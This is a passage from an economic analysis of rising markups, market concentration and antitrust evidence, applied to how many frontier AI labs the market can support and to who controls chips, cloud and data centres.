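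Estimates of the rise in average markups also depend on the method. Chris Edmond and colleagues found a smaller rise when they weighted firms by costs instead of sales, which they argue better measures the harm to the economy. Mert Demirer, who studied only manufacturers and allowed for labour-saving changes in technology, also found a smaller rise.

The latest dispute is about the data. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran the original code and found that it discarded 27 per cent of the observations, a step the published article does not mention. The code dropped firms in any year they did not report overheads or capital. Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS did not report overheads separately in some years. Firms that do not report them tend to have lower markups, and the gap has widened, so leaving them out makes the average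 markup rise faster.

When Benkard and colleagues put the missing firms back, finance and insurance accounted for almost all of the increase in the average markup. Much of that is an accounting artifact, because the database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as a cost. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 267 per cent in 2011 and 2,130 per cent in 2016. Without finance, the average markup rose only slightly, and the markups of existing firms fell.

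| Estimate | Main difference in method | Average markup at start | Average markup at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues | Original method | 1.21 (1980) | 1.61 (2016) |
| Demirer | Labour-saving technology, manufacturing only | 1.15 (1980) | 1.35 (2015) |
| Edmond and colleagues | Weights firms by cost | 1.10 (1980) | 1.25 (2015) |
| Traina | Counts overheads as variable | 1.10 | 1.16 (about forty years later) |
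| Benkard and colleagues | All firms with usable data, except finance | Just under 1.30 (mid-1980s) | 1.35 (2016) |

De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few small pharmaceutical firms, with large costs and hardly any sales, had distorted the new estimates. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) reports in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味* that the critics still found only half of the original rise after removing those observations. They also removed the entire pharmaceutical industry and got nearly the same result as before. Removing the whole industry is a fairer test than removing only the firms with low markups, and it makes the critics' case stronger than De Loecker and colleagues' reply.

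Some of the original findings hold even in the critics' data. Sales moved towards high-markup firms, and the highest markups rose, though by about half as much as first reported. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude that market power has risen since 1980, largely because market share moved between firms. The safest reading is probably that the average markup rose modestly, with the rise concentrated in a minority of large firms.

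### Concentration and the definition of a market

Concentration data have a similar problem. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales in an average American industry rose from 15 to 30 per cent in retail, from 24 to 35 per cent in finance and from 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing. Brookings, the Washington think tank, cited these figures, from research led by the economist David Autor, as a sign of trouble. Shapiro and Yurukoglu find them strikingly low. If four firms make 43 per cent of an industry's sales, at least six others must share the rest.

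The low figures come partly from the census categories, which don't match the choices customers face. One category covers all software publishers, from computer games to databases, and another combines toothpaste with laundry detergent. Lanier Benkard and co-authors used a consumer survey that separates such products and found much higher concentration, with a median HHI of 2,279. But concentration had been falling, with the four largest firms' share of sales in the median market going from about 77.5 per cent in 1994 to 72.5 per cent in 2019. The survey covers only consumer products sold nationwide, so it leaves out hospitals, local services and sales between businesses.

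Concentration can rise nationally while it falls locally. If a hundred cities of equal size each have their own monopoly hardware store, the HHI is 10,000 in every city but only 100 for the country. If two national chains then replace the local stores and split every city equally, the national HHI rises to 5,000 while the HHI in each city falls to 5,000. Customers can now choose between two stores instead of one, even though national concentration has risen fiftyfold. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found this pattern in American data, but most of the local sales figures in the commercial database they used were estimates, which weakens the evidence.

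*A Celebration of Concentration*, The Sling's reply to Shapiro and Yurukoglu, argues instead from experience that airline passengers, concert-goers and buyers of health insurance usually face one or two dominant firms and have seen prices rise. But prices can also rise because costs do, and Christopher Conlon and colleagues found that the sectors with the largest estimated increases in markups did not have larger price increases.

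Persistent profits are better evidence of entrenchment. According to Brookings, a very profitable American firm in the 1990s had about a 50 per cent chance of being similarly successful ten years later. By the 2010s, the chance was more than 80 per cent. Stiglitz would expect this if rivals no longer competed profits away. It could also happen if the best firms had become harder to copy for reasons unrelated to antitrust.

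### What happens after lawsuits and mergers

The most direct test of enforcement compares places where the government sued with places where it did not. Babina, Barkai and colleagues (2024), in *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity*, collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department filed between 1971 and 2018 and matched them to confidential census records. If the department sued waste haulers in Louisiana, the researchers compared haulers there with those in other states, before and after the suit. They included only industries with local customers, so that a suit in one state would have little effect on firms in another.

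After an antitrust suit, employment in the industry rose by 5.4 per cent and the rate of new business formation rose by 4.1 per cent, relative to the same industry elsewhere. Payroll grew faster than employment, so average pay rose. Sales hardly changed even though employment grew, which suggests that the industry produced more and charged less. New firms were still entering at a higher rate many years later. The barriers to entry came down only after the government acted, which fits Stiglitz's view that high prices alone may not attract rivals.

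These effects don't measure what the United States lost after 1980. The department chooses the suits it expects to win, so additional suits might achieve less. The study also leaves out mergers and nationally dominant firms, and bid-rigging is the most common violation in it. The department brought more price-fixing cases after 1980, so the study mainly measures a kind of enforcement that grew, and it gives little information about suits against monopolists, which nearly disappeared.

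In 1956, a settlement with the government required AT&T to license all of Bell Labs' existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation by other companies. This is a single case, but it shows that an order against a monopolist can have effects well beyond lower prices.

The best-known evidence on mergers is a review by the economist John Kwoka, who gathered studies of 119 products whose makers had merged or formed joint ventures. Prices rose for nearly two-thirds of the products, and for about a fifth they rose by 20 per cent or more. The antitrust agencies had acted against only 38 per cent of the deals, and Kwoka concluded that they had been too tolerant.

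Shapiro and Yurukoglu object that the sample is small and old. It includes only 42 individually studied mergers, none later than 2006, and 24 of them were in oil, airlines or scientific journals. Kwoka also reviewed 17 studies that estimated the price effects of groups of mergers. Their simple average is a price increase of 5.4 per cent, but weighting each study by its number of mergers gives a decrease of 2.6 per cent. More recent work on 126 mergers in packaged consumer goods found an average increase of 1.5 per cent, or a small decrease with a different comparison group.

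Hospitals are the clearest case of harm. A study of 558 hospital mergers between 2009 and 2016 found that prices rose about 5 per cent on average, and increases of 20 to 30 per cent are common when nearby hospitals merge in a concentrated area. The Justice Department also failed when it let Whirlpool buy its rival Maytag in 2006. Its leaders believed imports would keep prices down, but the price of Whirlpool's clothes dryers rose 17 per cent. Whirlpool then persuaded the government to put tariffs on the imports.

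A change in the law in 2000 offers a cleaner test of weaker enforcement. Congress raised the size above which firms must report a merger to the antitrust agencies, exempting about 70 per cent of previously reportable deals. Thomas Wollmann found that competitors then merged more often just below the new threshold. In pharmaceuticals, Feng and colleagues found large price increases after acquisitions too small to report, and none after larger ones.

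The average merger still raises prices too little to explain the headline rise in markups. If costs stay the same, an increase in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 raises prices by a third. At 1.5 per cent per merger, that would take about nineteen successive mergers in every market. Weak merger control could account for a large part of the rise only if the original markup estimates are too high or a few mergers did much more damage than the typical one.

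### The United States and Europe

Europe offers a test because its authorities did not adopt the Chicago School's assumptions to the same extent. In *How EU Markets Became More Competitive than US Markets* (2018), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argue that American markets used to be more competitive than European ones, but that European markets now have lower concentration and lower excess profits in many industries. They credit the European Union's independent regulators. Each government feared that another country might capture a common regulator, so they made it more independent than any of them would have made its own.

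*Market Governance as a Balance of Power* (Vogel 2023) cites Philippon's estimate that American GDP would be 5 per cent higher if the economy were as competitive as it was twenty years earlier. The estimate covers reduced competition from all causes, so it is an upper limit on the cost of weak enforcement.

Other researchers have found that concentration rose in Europe too. Using broad industry categories like those in the American census, two studies found that the share of the four largest firms rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, from an average of around 30 per cent. In narrower product markets, this share rose by 0.75 points in Europe and 0.5 points in the United States between 2012 and 2019. De Loecker and Eeckhout found that European markups had risen by about as much as American ones. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that European concentration, markups and profits had moved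 in the same direction as in other advanced economies, though somewhat less than in the United States.

If stricter enforcement could have prevented the rise, Europe should have avoided most of it. The comparison has weaknesses, and Shapiro and Yurukoglu themselves call it crude. Many large firms sell on both continents, so a merger that Washington allows can raise concentration in Europe. American ideas also influenced European enforcement, so Europe is not an independent control group. Even so, the similarity suggests that most of the rise came from causes common to both economies, and a smaller part from American policy.

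### Explanations that do not depend on enforcement

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, uses tax records to measure the share of all corporate assets owned by the largest American companies. The top 1 per cent of corporations held about 70 per cent in the early 1930s and 97 per cent in the 2010s. The share rose through the 1950s and 1960s, when the Supreme Court was blocking mergers between grocery chains with a few per cent of a city's sales. Weaker enforcement therefore cannot have started the trend, though it may have kept it going. In the paper's data, concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. The figures describe the size of companies in broad sectors, however, and a large company may still face strong competitors in each of its markets.

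Autor and his co-authors explain the recent rise in concentration and markups with "superstar" firms. When customers can compare prices more easily, perhaps because they shop online, the most efficient firm gains sales from the others. Its markup is higher because its costs are lower, so concentration and the average markup both rise even if no firm raises its price. Sharat Ganapati found that industries that became more concentrated also tended to increase their output and productivity more, which fits this account better than a simple story of monopolists restricting supply.

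Technological progress was also the main cause of changes in markups in several studies that follow single industries over decades, according to a review by Miller (2024), *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*. Bridgman, an economist at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that markups in American manufacturing rose while productivity was growing fast and stopped rising when productivity growth slowed.

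A superstar firm can also use its lead to keep others out. Sales would shift towards high-markup firms in the same way if a dominant company bought its challengers or signed their customers to exclusive contracts. In Stiglitz's account of Microsoft, Windows first won by attracting software developers, and Microsoft then defended its position illegally. Aggregate data cannot distinguish competitive success from exclusion, so antitrust lawyers and economists have to look at each industry.

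Shapiro, the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist under President Obama, stands between Stiglitz and the Chicago School. He favours strict control of mergers between competitors and thinks some court decisions have made enforcement too hard. As an expert for the department, he advised that the Whirlpool deal would harm competition. With Yurukoglu, he argues for stopping dominant firms from blocking or buying emerging rivals. But he denies that the data on concentration and markups show a general decline in competition, and he opposes returning to the merger rules of the 1960s. One can therefore agree with him that enforcement was too lax without believing that this transformed the economy.

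### How much to assume about AI

These results support only a small default estimate of how much stronger enforcement would increase the number of frontier labs. Babina and colleagues' figure for new businesses, 4.1 per cent, would add about a sixth of a lab to a market of four. That figure comes from local industries with many small firms, so it is a poor guide to AI, but nothing in the economy-wide evidence justifies assuming that stricter enforcement would have produced two or three more labs.

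Frontier AI also looks more like the industries in which technology explains concentration. Its companies spend heavily on research and computing, their products improve quickly, and the leaders grew mainly by building better models. Kwon and his co-authors found that concentration rose most over a century in industries of this sort.

Suppose two leading labs merged, and business customers regarded them as their best options, with few others close. The hospital studies would then be the more relevant evidence, and prices might rise by a tenth or more. In packaged goods, where shoppers can choose among many brands, mergers had an average effect on prices close to zero. An official reviewing a merger of AI labs should therefore consider how many close substitutes would remain, as well as how many companies train large models.

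Much less is known about the suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Almost none of the merger studies concern goods that one business sells to another, and few cover fast-changing technology, because researchers find it hard to tell a price increase from an improvement in quality. Studies of vertical mergers, between firms at different stages of supply, have mixed results. Enforcement against these suppliers could have an effect anywhere from negligible to large, and the Bell Labs settlement is a reason to take the possibility of a large effect seriously. A dominant supplier's patents, software or contracts may hold back many other firms, and average results from price-fixing cases do not measure how much those firms would gain from access.

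## Fixed costs and how many frontier labs a market can hold

Strict antitrust enforcement could not have produced fifty frontier labs if the market has room for only five. A lab spends heavily on a leading model before any customer pays for it, and it has to recover that money from its share of a limited market. How many labs can do so depends on how much a model costs to develop, how hard the labs compete on price, and whether they keep spending more to build a better model than their rivals.

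### Natural monopoly

Economists test for a natural monopoly, where a single firm is the cheapest way to serve a market, by a condition on costs called subadditivity. Let *C*(*Q*) be the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, and split *Q* into two parts, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. Costs are subadditive if, however one splits it,

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

An electricity grid is the usual example. If two companies each served half the houses on a street, both would have to lay cables along it, and the residents would pay for two sets of cables without getting any more electricity.

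*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) puts AI in the same class as railways, electric grids and telephone networks. Ordinary software costs much more to write than to copy, but writing it is still cheap compared with building a power plant, so Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, sees little waste in having several competing programs. Training a large machine-learning system takes far more computing, while each query to the finished system costs comparatively little. The average cost of a query therefore falls as queries increase, so the system with the most users has the lowest average cost. He concludes that governments might regulate such systems as they once regulated railways. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, he and the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman extended the argument to the whole AI supply chain, parts of which they consider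 monopolistic or oligopolistic.

The definition is too broad, because almost any product with a development cost meets it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run for all its users. One lab could serve everyone for $6 billion. Two labs with half the users each would spend $7 billion, because both have to train a model. Costs are therefore subadditive, and the second lab adds about 17 per cent to the total cost. If the running cost rises to $50 billion, costs are still subadditive, but the second lab adds only 2 per cent. A second electricity grid, by contrast, might nearly double the total cost. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, complains that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn" that lawyers can describe in theory but never find, and proposes a five-part test for when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly.

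In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib add that a firm's costs may stop falling once it reaches capacity. A second ping-pong ball factory is a waste if the first can meet world demand, but if demand outgrows the first, a rival may build the next one as cheaply as the original owner could. AI labs do run into capacity limits. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which the company blamed mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice. Such capacity costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. But a second lab would rent from the same suppliers, so a chip shortage raises costs for the industry without making two labs cheaper than one.

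Price competition, as well as waste, can keep a second firm out of the market. Stiglitz argued in 1987 that two sellers of identical products would undercut each other until neither recovered even a small sunk cost. A small training cost therefore doesn't guarantee room for a second lab. The labs must also differ in what they offer, or have too few chips to serve all of each other's customers.

Both conditions hold to some degree. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at code and another at mathematics, so many customers may keep paying for several. Narechania accepts that several products can survive if they are different enough, such as a song recommender that matches genres and another that matches lyrics.

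### What a frontier model costs

Most published cost estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. Estimates vary even for a single run. GPT-4's final run in 2022 cost about $40 million, counting electricity and wear on the chips, while OpenAI has said that training the model cost over $100 million. Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that pricing runs at cloud rental rates gives figures about twice as high on average as counting electricity and chip wear. They expect rental rates to overstate the cost, because the big developers own their chips or rent them at private rates. Using rental rates, they found that the cost of frontier runs had been growing about 2.6-fold a year.

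More recent estimates disagree about how fast training costs are growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. This fits its other figures, since the computing used for training has grown fivefold a year and a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the most expensive run to date and finds only a tenfold rise since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, or about a doubling each year. At 3.5-fold annual growth from GPT-4's $40 million, the leading run would now cost more than $2 billion. Labs rarely publish such details any more, so the database may be missing the most expensive runs. A reasonable range for the leading run's cost is several hundred million dollars to a few billion.

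Besides the final training run, a lab pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2025 report that each attempt at training GPT-5 cost about $500 million and that the attempts were still failing. By contrast, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, though critics say this figure leaves out the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published costs also leave out research, and that once the research exists, anyone can repeat the run.

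Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, three developers for which it found data. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

| Lab and period | Revenue | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving customers | Staff |
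|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5bn | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | $2.9bn (includes other costs) |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53m | $142m | $38m | $48m |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27m | $183m | $9m | $72m |

Research and training compute made up 42 to 59 per cent of each lab's costs, more than the lab spent on serving customers. If a frontier run cost about $400 million in 2025, it was about a tenth of Anthropic's spending on research and training compute. A newcomer that raised enough for one final run would therefore have a small fraction of the money it needed. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028, according to OODA Loop.

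### Economies of scale and scope

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of a general-purpose model into three parts. The first is the fixed cost of pre-training the model on huge amounts of general data. The second is a smaller fixed cost, for each area of application, of fine-tuning the model with specialised data. The third is the variable cost of each answer. Economies of scale arise because the developer spreads the fixed costs over more answers as use grows.

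Economies of scope arise because one pre-trained model can serve many purposes, such as editing text, planning a holiday, finding errors in code and giving health advice. Suppose pre-training costs $1 billion, and fine-tuning costs $20 million for each of ten professions. A lab that serves all ten spends $1.2 billion, or $120 million per profession. A specialist that pre-trained its own model for lawyers alone would spend $1.02 billion. Specialists will therefore usually build on another company's model, so there can be thousands of AI applications but only a handful of companies training the models they use.

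Combining staff and chips also creates economies of scope. Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work, and they learn from one another, so a newcomer usually has to hire people from the leading labs and pay them extra to move. Scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more training compute, make large investments less risky and so encourage well-funded labs to spend more.

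Korinek and Vipra conclude that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as the cost of building a leading model rises. They call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, and suspect that it contributed to the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired much of the staff of three struggling start-ups. But the market is growing too, and in late 2024 they could not tell whether investment needs or expected profits would grow faster.

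### A worked example

The economist John Sutton's work on sunk costs gives a way to think about this race between cost and market size. In the simplest case, customers spend a total of *S* a year on AI models, and each lab must spend a fixed amount *F* a year on development before it can sell anything. The *N* labs are identical, and each decides how much output to sell, knowing that the price falls as total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition, and it suits industries in which firms must commit to capacity, as labs do when they reserve chips.

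Let *P* be the price of a unit of output and *c* the cost of serving it. If total spending is fixed, a 1 per cent rise in total output lowers the price by 1 per cent. A lab that sells one more unit gains *P* but, because it makes 1/*N* of all sales, loses *P*/*N* on the units it was already selling. It expands until the net gain equals the cost:

*P* − *P*/*N* = *c*

So the lab's margin, (*P* − *c*)/*P*, equals 1/*N*, which is also its market share. Each lab has sales of *S*/*N* and keeps a fraction 1/*N* of them, which leaves *S*/*N*² to pay for development. New labs enter as long as this exceeds *F*, and entry stops when *S*/*N*² = *F*. The market then holds

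*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

With spending of $100 billion and an entry cost of $1 billion, there is room for 10 labs. Each sells $10 billion and keeps a tenth of it, which just covers the $1 billion development cost. If spending grows to $400 billion, there is room for 20. The number of labs grows more slowly than the market because each additional lab lowers everyone's margin.

But a lab can choose to spend more than the minimum to get a better model than its rivals. Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost: firms choose how much to sink, and they sink more as the prize grows. Let *u* be a model's quality, measured by what buyers will pay, so that a model with twice the *u* sells at twice the price. Suppose that developing a model of quality *u* costs

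*F* = *u*^γ

A lab that wants 1 per cent more quality must then spend γ per cent more on development. Whether it should do so depends on how much profit the extra quality brings in:

1. A lab's margin equals its share of sales, as before, so its profit before development costs is *S* times the square of its share.
2. If one of *N* equal labs improves its quality by 1 per cent, it can't raise its price by the full 1 per cent, because it wins customers and the going price for a given quality falls by 1/*N* per cent. Its own price therefore rises by (*N* − 1)/*N* per cent.
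3. The lab's share is 1 − *c*/*P*. Since *c*/*P* starts at (*N* − 1)/*N*, the price rise adds (*N* − 1)²/*N*² percentage points to its share.
4. The share started at 1/*N*, so it has grown by (*N* − 1)²/*N* per cent. Profit depends on the square of the share, so it grows by twice as much, 2(*N* − 1)²/*N* per cent.

With free entry, each lab's profit before development costs just covers those costs. The two amounts are equal, so a 1 per cent improvement is worth making until the percentage rise in profit equals the percentage rise in cost:

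2(*N* − 1)²/*N* = γ

Dividing by 2 and multiplying out the square gives

*N* + 1/*N* = 2 + γ/2

The number of labs the market can hold no longer depends on market spending *S*. In a larger market, labs gain more from improving quality, so they spend more on it, and the extra spending uses up the revenue that could have supported more labs.

Suppose that γ is 4 and there are four labs. A 1 per cent improvement raises a lab's profit by 4.5 per cent and its development cost by 4 per cent, so every lab spends more. Once they have all improved, none has gained any share, and they can no longer cover their higher costs. The formula gives 3.7, so the market has room for three labs.

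| γ | Cost of doubling a model's value to buyers | Number of labs | Development spending per lab, *S* = $100bn | Development spending per lab, *S* = $400bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 | $14.6bn | $58bn |
| 4 | 16 times as much | 3.7 | $7.2bn | $29bn |
| 8 | 256 times as much | 5.8 | $2.9bn | $12bn |

When γ is low, labs can easily raise quality by spending more, so the market becomes a contest between a few labs with very large budgets. More labs can survive when γ is high, because outspending a rival achieves little.

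Nobody has measured γ for AI. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If "several" means a factor of 100, γ is about 6.6 and the market can hold five labs. If it means a factor of 1,000, γ is about 10 and the market can hold nearly seven. But test performance is not the same as value to a buyer. A coding model that finishes 95 per cent of jobs unaided may be worth several times as much as one that finishes 80 per cent, because an engineer has to check far less of its work. In that case, γ and the number of labs are both much lower.

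Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. Five labs would fit a γ of 6.4, but this doesn't test the theory, because some value of γ would fit any number of labs above one. The formula's firmer prediction is that the number of labs doesn't grow with the market.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the cost of entry were the same everywhere, a market a tenth of the size would hold about a third as many labs. But China has about as many serious developers as the United States, with much smaller budgets, which is what we would expect if labs race to improve quality. This is only rough evidence, because some of the Chinese firms have rich parent companies that can cover their losses,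 and the Chinese firms trail the American leaders.

The model leaves out several features of the industry that would change the answer:

- If labs had spare chips and near-identical models, they would compete on price, and the market might support only one. Korinek and Vipra thought competition was close to this in 2024, when prices barely covered the cost of running the models.
- Buyers in the model all rank the products in the same order. When they disagree, more labs can survive.
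- Total spending doesn't depend on quality, but better AI will probably attract spending from elsewhere, such as wages.
- Each lab pays for its own quality. If rivals can copy its advances cheaply, outspending them is less worthwhile, so budgets shrink and there is room for more labs.
- Investors can pay for losses for years, so there may be more labs at any moment than the market can support.

### Is training cost small beside demand?

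Goldstein and Salib argue that people who compare AI to railways should look instead at the ratio of fixed cost to demand. ChatGPT has over 900 million users. If training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion, running it for those users cost perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI took in more than $13 billion in 2025, then training cost only about 8 per cent of revenue. Goldstein and Salib don't think a cost of that size could keep rivals out.

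The calculation counts one training run and leaves out the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib say in a footnote that the labs' losses probably come from heavy investment in research, development and growth. But research is a fixed cost too, since a lab pays the same for an experiment whether the finished model has a thousand users or a billion. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's research and training compute cost the equivalent of 91 per cent of its revenue in 2025.

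Spending in 2026 further supports their argument. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on them, about 59 per cent of revenue. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so the share spent on research and training must have been lower still, well down from 91 per cent. Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, much faster than its compute bill.

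OpenAI looks different, having spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. Its revenue rose nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its compute spending has been tripling each year, and so has its revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue went from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. This fits Sutton's theory, which predicts that the cost of competing in a market grows as fast as the market.

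The labs' plans also depend on a much larger market. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye, close to the $100 billion in the worked example. If γ is 4, a lab in a market of that size could recover about $7 billion a year of development spending. OpenAI plans to spend $121 billion on research computing in 2028, and would need a market of about $1.7 trillion to recover it. It may expect the AI market to reach that size before long, or it may be betting that some of its rivals will drop out and leave the market more concentrated.

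Goldstein and Salib also argue that the cost of training a model of given quality halves about every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they say, railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly, because a competitor could soon have built a second line cheaply. This argument is strong for last year's models, which matter to many customers. At the frontier, though, labs can use the savings to train a better model. In the worked example, halving the cost of every level of quality leaves the number of labs unchanged, because each lab buys more quality for the same money and γ does not change.

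Goldstein and Salib are right that AI isn't a natural monopoly like an electricity grid, but they understate the fixed costs of staying at the frontier. Those costs probably leave room for three to seven frontier labs.

### What strict enforcement would leave in place

If that range is right, most of the concentration among frontier labs would exist even with strict antitrust enforcement. Blocking mergers could not have produced thirty frontier labs, because that many couldn't all have recovered their research spending. Neither the 1960s merger rules nor a court more willing to rule against monopolists would have changed this.

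High chip prices probably don't explain the small number of frontier labs either. If Nvidia charges every lab twice the competitive price, every level of quality costs twice as much. The number of labs the market can hold still depends only on γ, so the overcharge makes models worse without driving any lab out. If entry instead had a fixed cost, doubling it would cut the number of labs by about 30 per cent, for example from ten to seven. AI seems closer to the quality race, since labs have kept spending far more than the minimum needed to sell a model.

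A supplier that treats labs differently could do more damage. If a cloud company gave one lab cheap chips and made another wait, the second would have to pay more for the same quality and could drop out of a market that had room for both. Anthropic's costly short-term capacity shows how much terms can differ, although nothing suggests that its suppliers singled it out. Enforcement could also keep the number of labs from falling below what the market can hold. If two of five labs merged, a newcomer would in theory replace the lost lab, but it would first have to raise billions and hire a research team, and customers would have fewer choices in the meantime.

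### Why the same few labs need not last

Sutton's formula gives the number of labs and is silent about which ones they are, so it cannot show whether they are entrenched.

The ranking of frontier labs has already changed a great deal. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft had 30 per cent using OpenAI's models, and Google DeepMind had 7 per cent. Anthropic was small enough to be counted under "others". In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to The Next Web. Goldstein and Salib note that Google was the obvious candidate for a monopoly in 2017. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and computers to exploit it, but it fell behind two start-ups.

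Leading labs may be vulnerable because their spending on models loses its value quickly. Railway track laid in 1870 could still carry trains in 1900, but a model trained in 2023 has few paying customers today. Every lab has to pay for development again with each generation, so a newcomer with enough money needs to match only the next round of spending.

Past spending still helps a lab because it leaves behind skilled staff, unpublished research and revenue to pay for the next model. Korinek and Vipra describe a further advantage, an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab with the best internal models can use them to develop the next generation faster, and may pull further ahead each time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. If the loop is strong, the market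 could end up with fewer labs than the formula suggests, and with the same leader for a long time. Antitrust law would not prevent this unless it made labs share their research.

Existing labs can also overtake one another more easily than an outsider can join them. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, when it was already a serious competitor. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent that much about every four days.

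## Compute: who controls chips, cloud and data centres

A newcomer that wanted to match Anthropic's spending on compute would need chips as well as money. It would depend on a few dominant companies at every step of the supply chain, and most of these owe little of their position to American antitrust policy. The cloud companies are a partial exception, because their contracts with labs could keep competitors out for years.

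### From lithography machines to the power grid

The chip supply chain starts with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which no other company sells. ASML's customers include the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, and it makes the processors that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives for the most advanced chips. A new factory for these chips costs more than $20 billion and takes three to five years to build. Its owner then has to learn to make chips with few defects, which has delayed both Samsung and Intel by years.

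Accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, also need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips that feed them data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging limits the number of finished accelerators, even if TSMC can make more processors.

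Nvidia's share of accelerators depends on which chips are counted. The Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*, puts it at about 90 per cent, the same as the OECD's 2023 figure for graphics processors. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (from 2022) that could do the same work. By that measure, Nvidia shipped 65.5 per cent of the computing power in the last quarter of 2025, Google about 22 per cent, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei the rest.

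The two figures are compatible, because Nvidia's share of Voronoi's total rises to 89 per cent when Google's and Amazon's chips are excluded. Labs can rent Google's chips, so the broader count is probably more relevant to them. Even that count gives an HHI of about 4,800.

Nvidia also makes the kind of profit we would expect from a company with market power. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Operating expenses, which include research, were only 8 per cent of revenue, leaving an operating profit of 67 cents on every dollar of revenue.

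| Layer | Leading firms | Latest share | What an entrant would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | All sales | Well over a decade |
| Foundries | TSMC | About 70% of revenue, 2025 | Three to five years per factory, and longer to match TSMC's quality |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, 2025 | Several years, even with state support |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, Google | 66% and 22% of computing power shipped, late 2025 | Several years for a chip, and longer for its software |
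| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of AI computing power owned, late 2025 | Four months to two years, given chips and power |
| Electricity | Local utilities | Often a regional monopoly | Several years where the grid is full |

Money alone may not get a data centre running, as the last two rows show. In 2024, xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, took about four months to fit out its first large site in an old factory. Waiting for a new grid connection can take far longer, so some companies now install their own gas turbines instead. The OECD warns that control of power generation and grid connections could itself become a source of market power.

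### Who buys and owns the computing power

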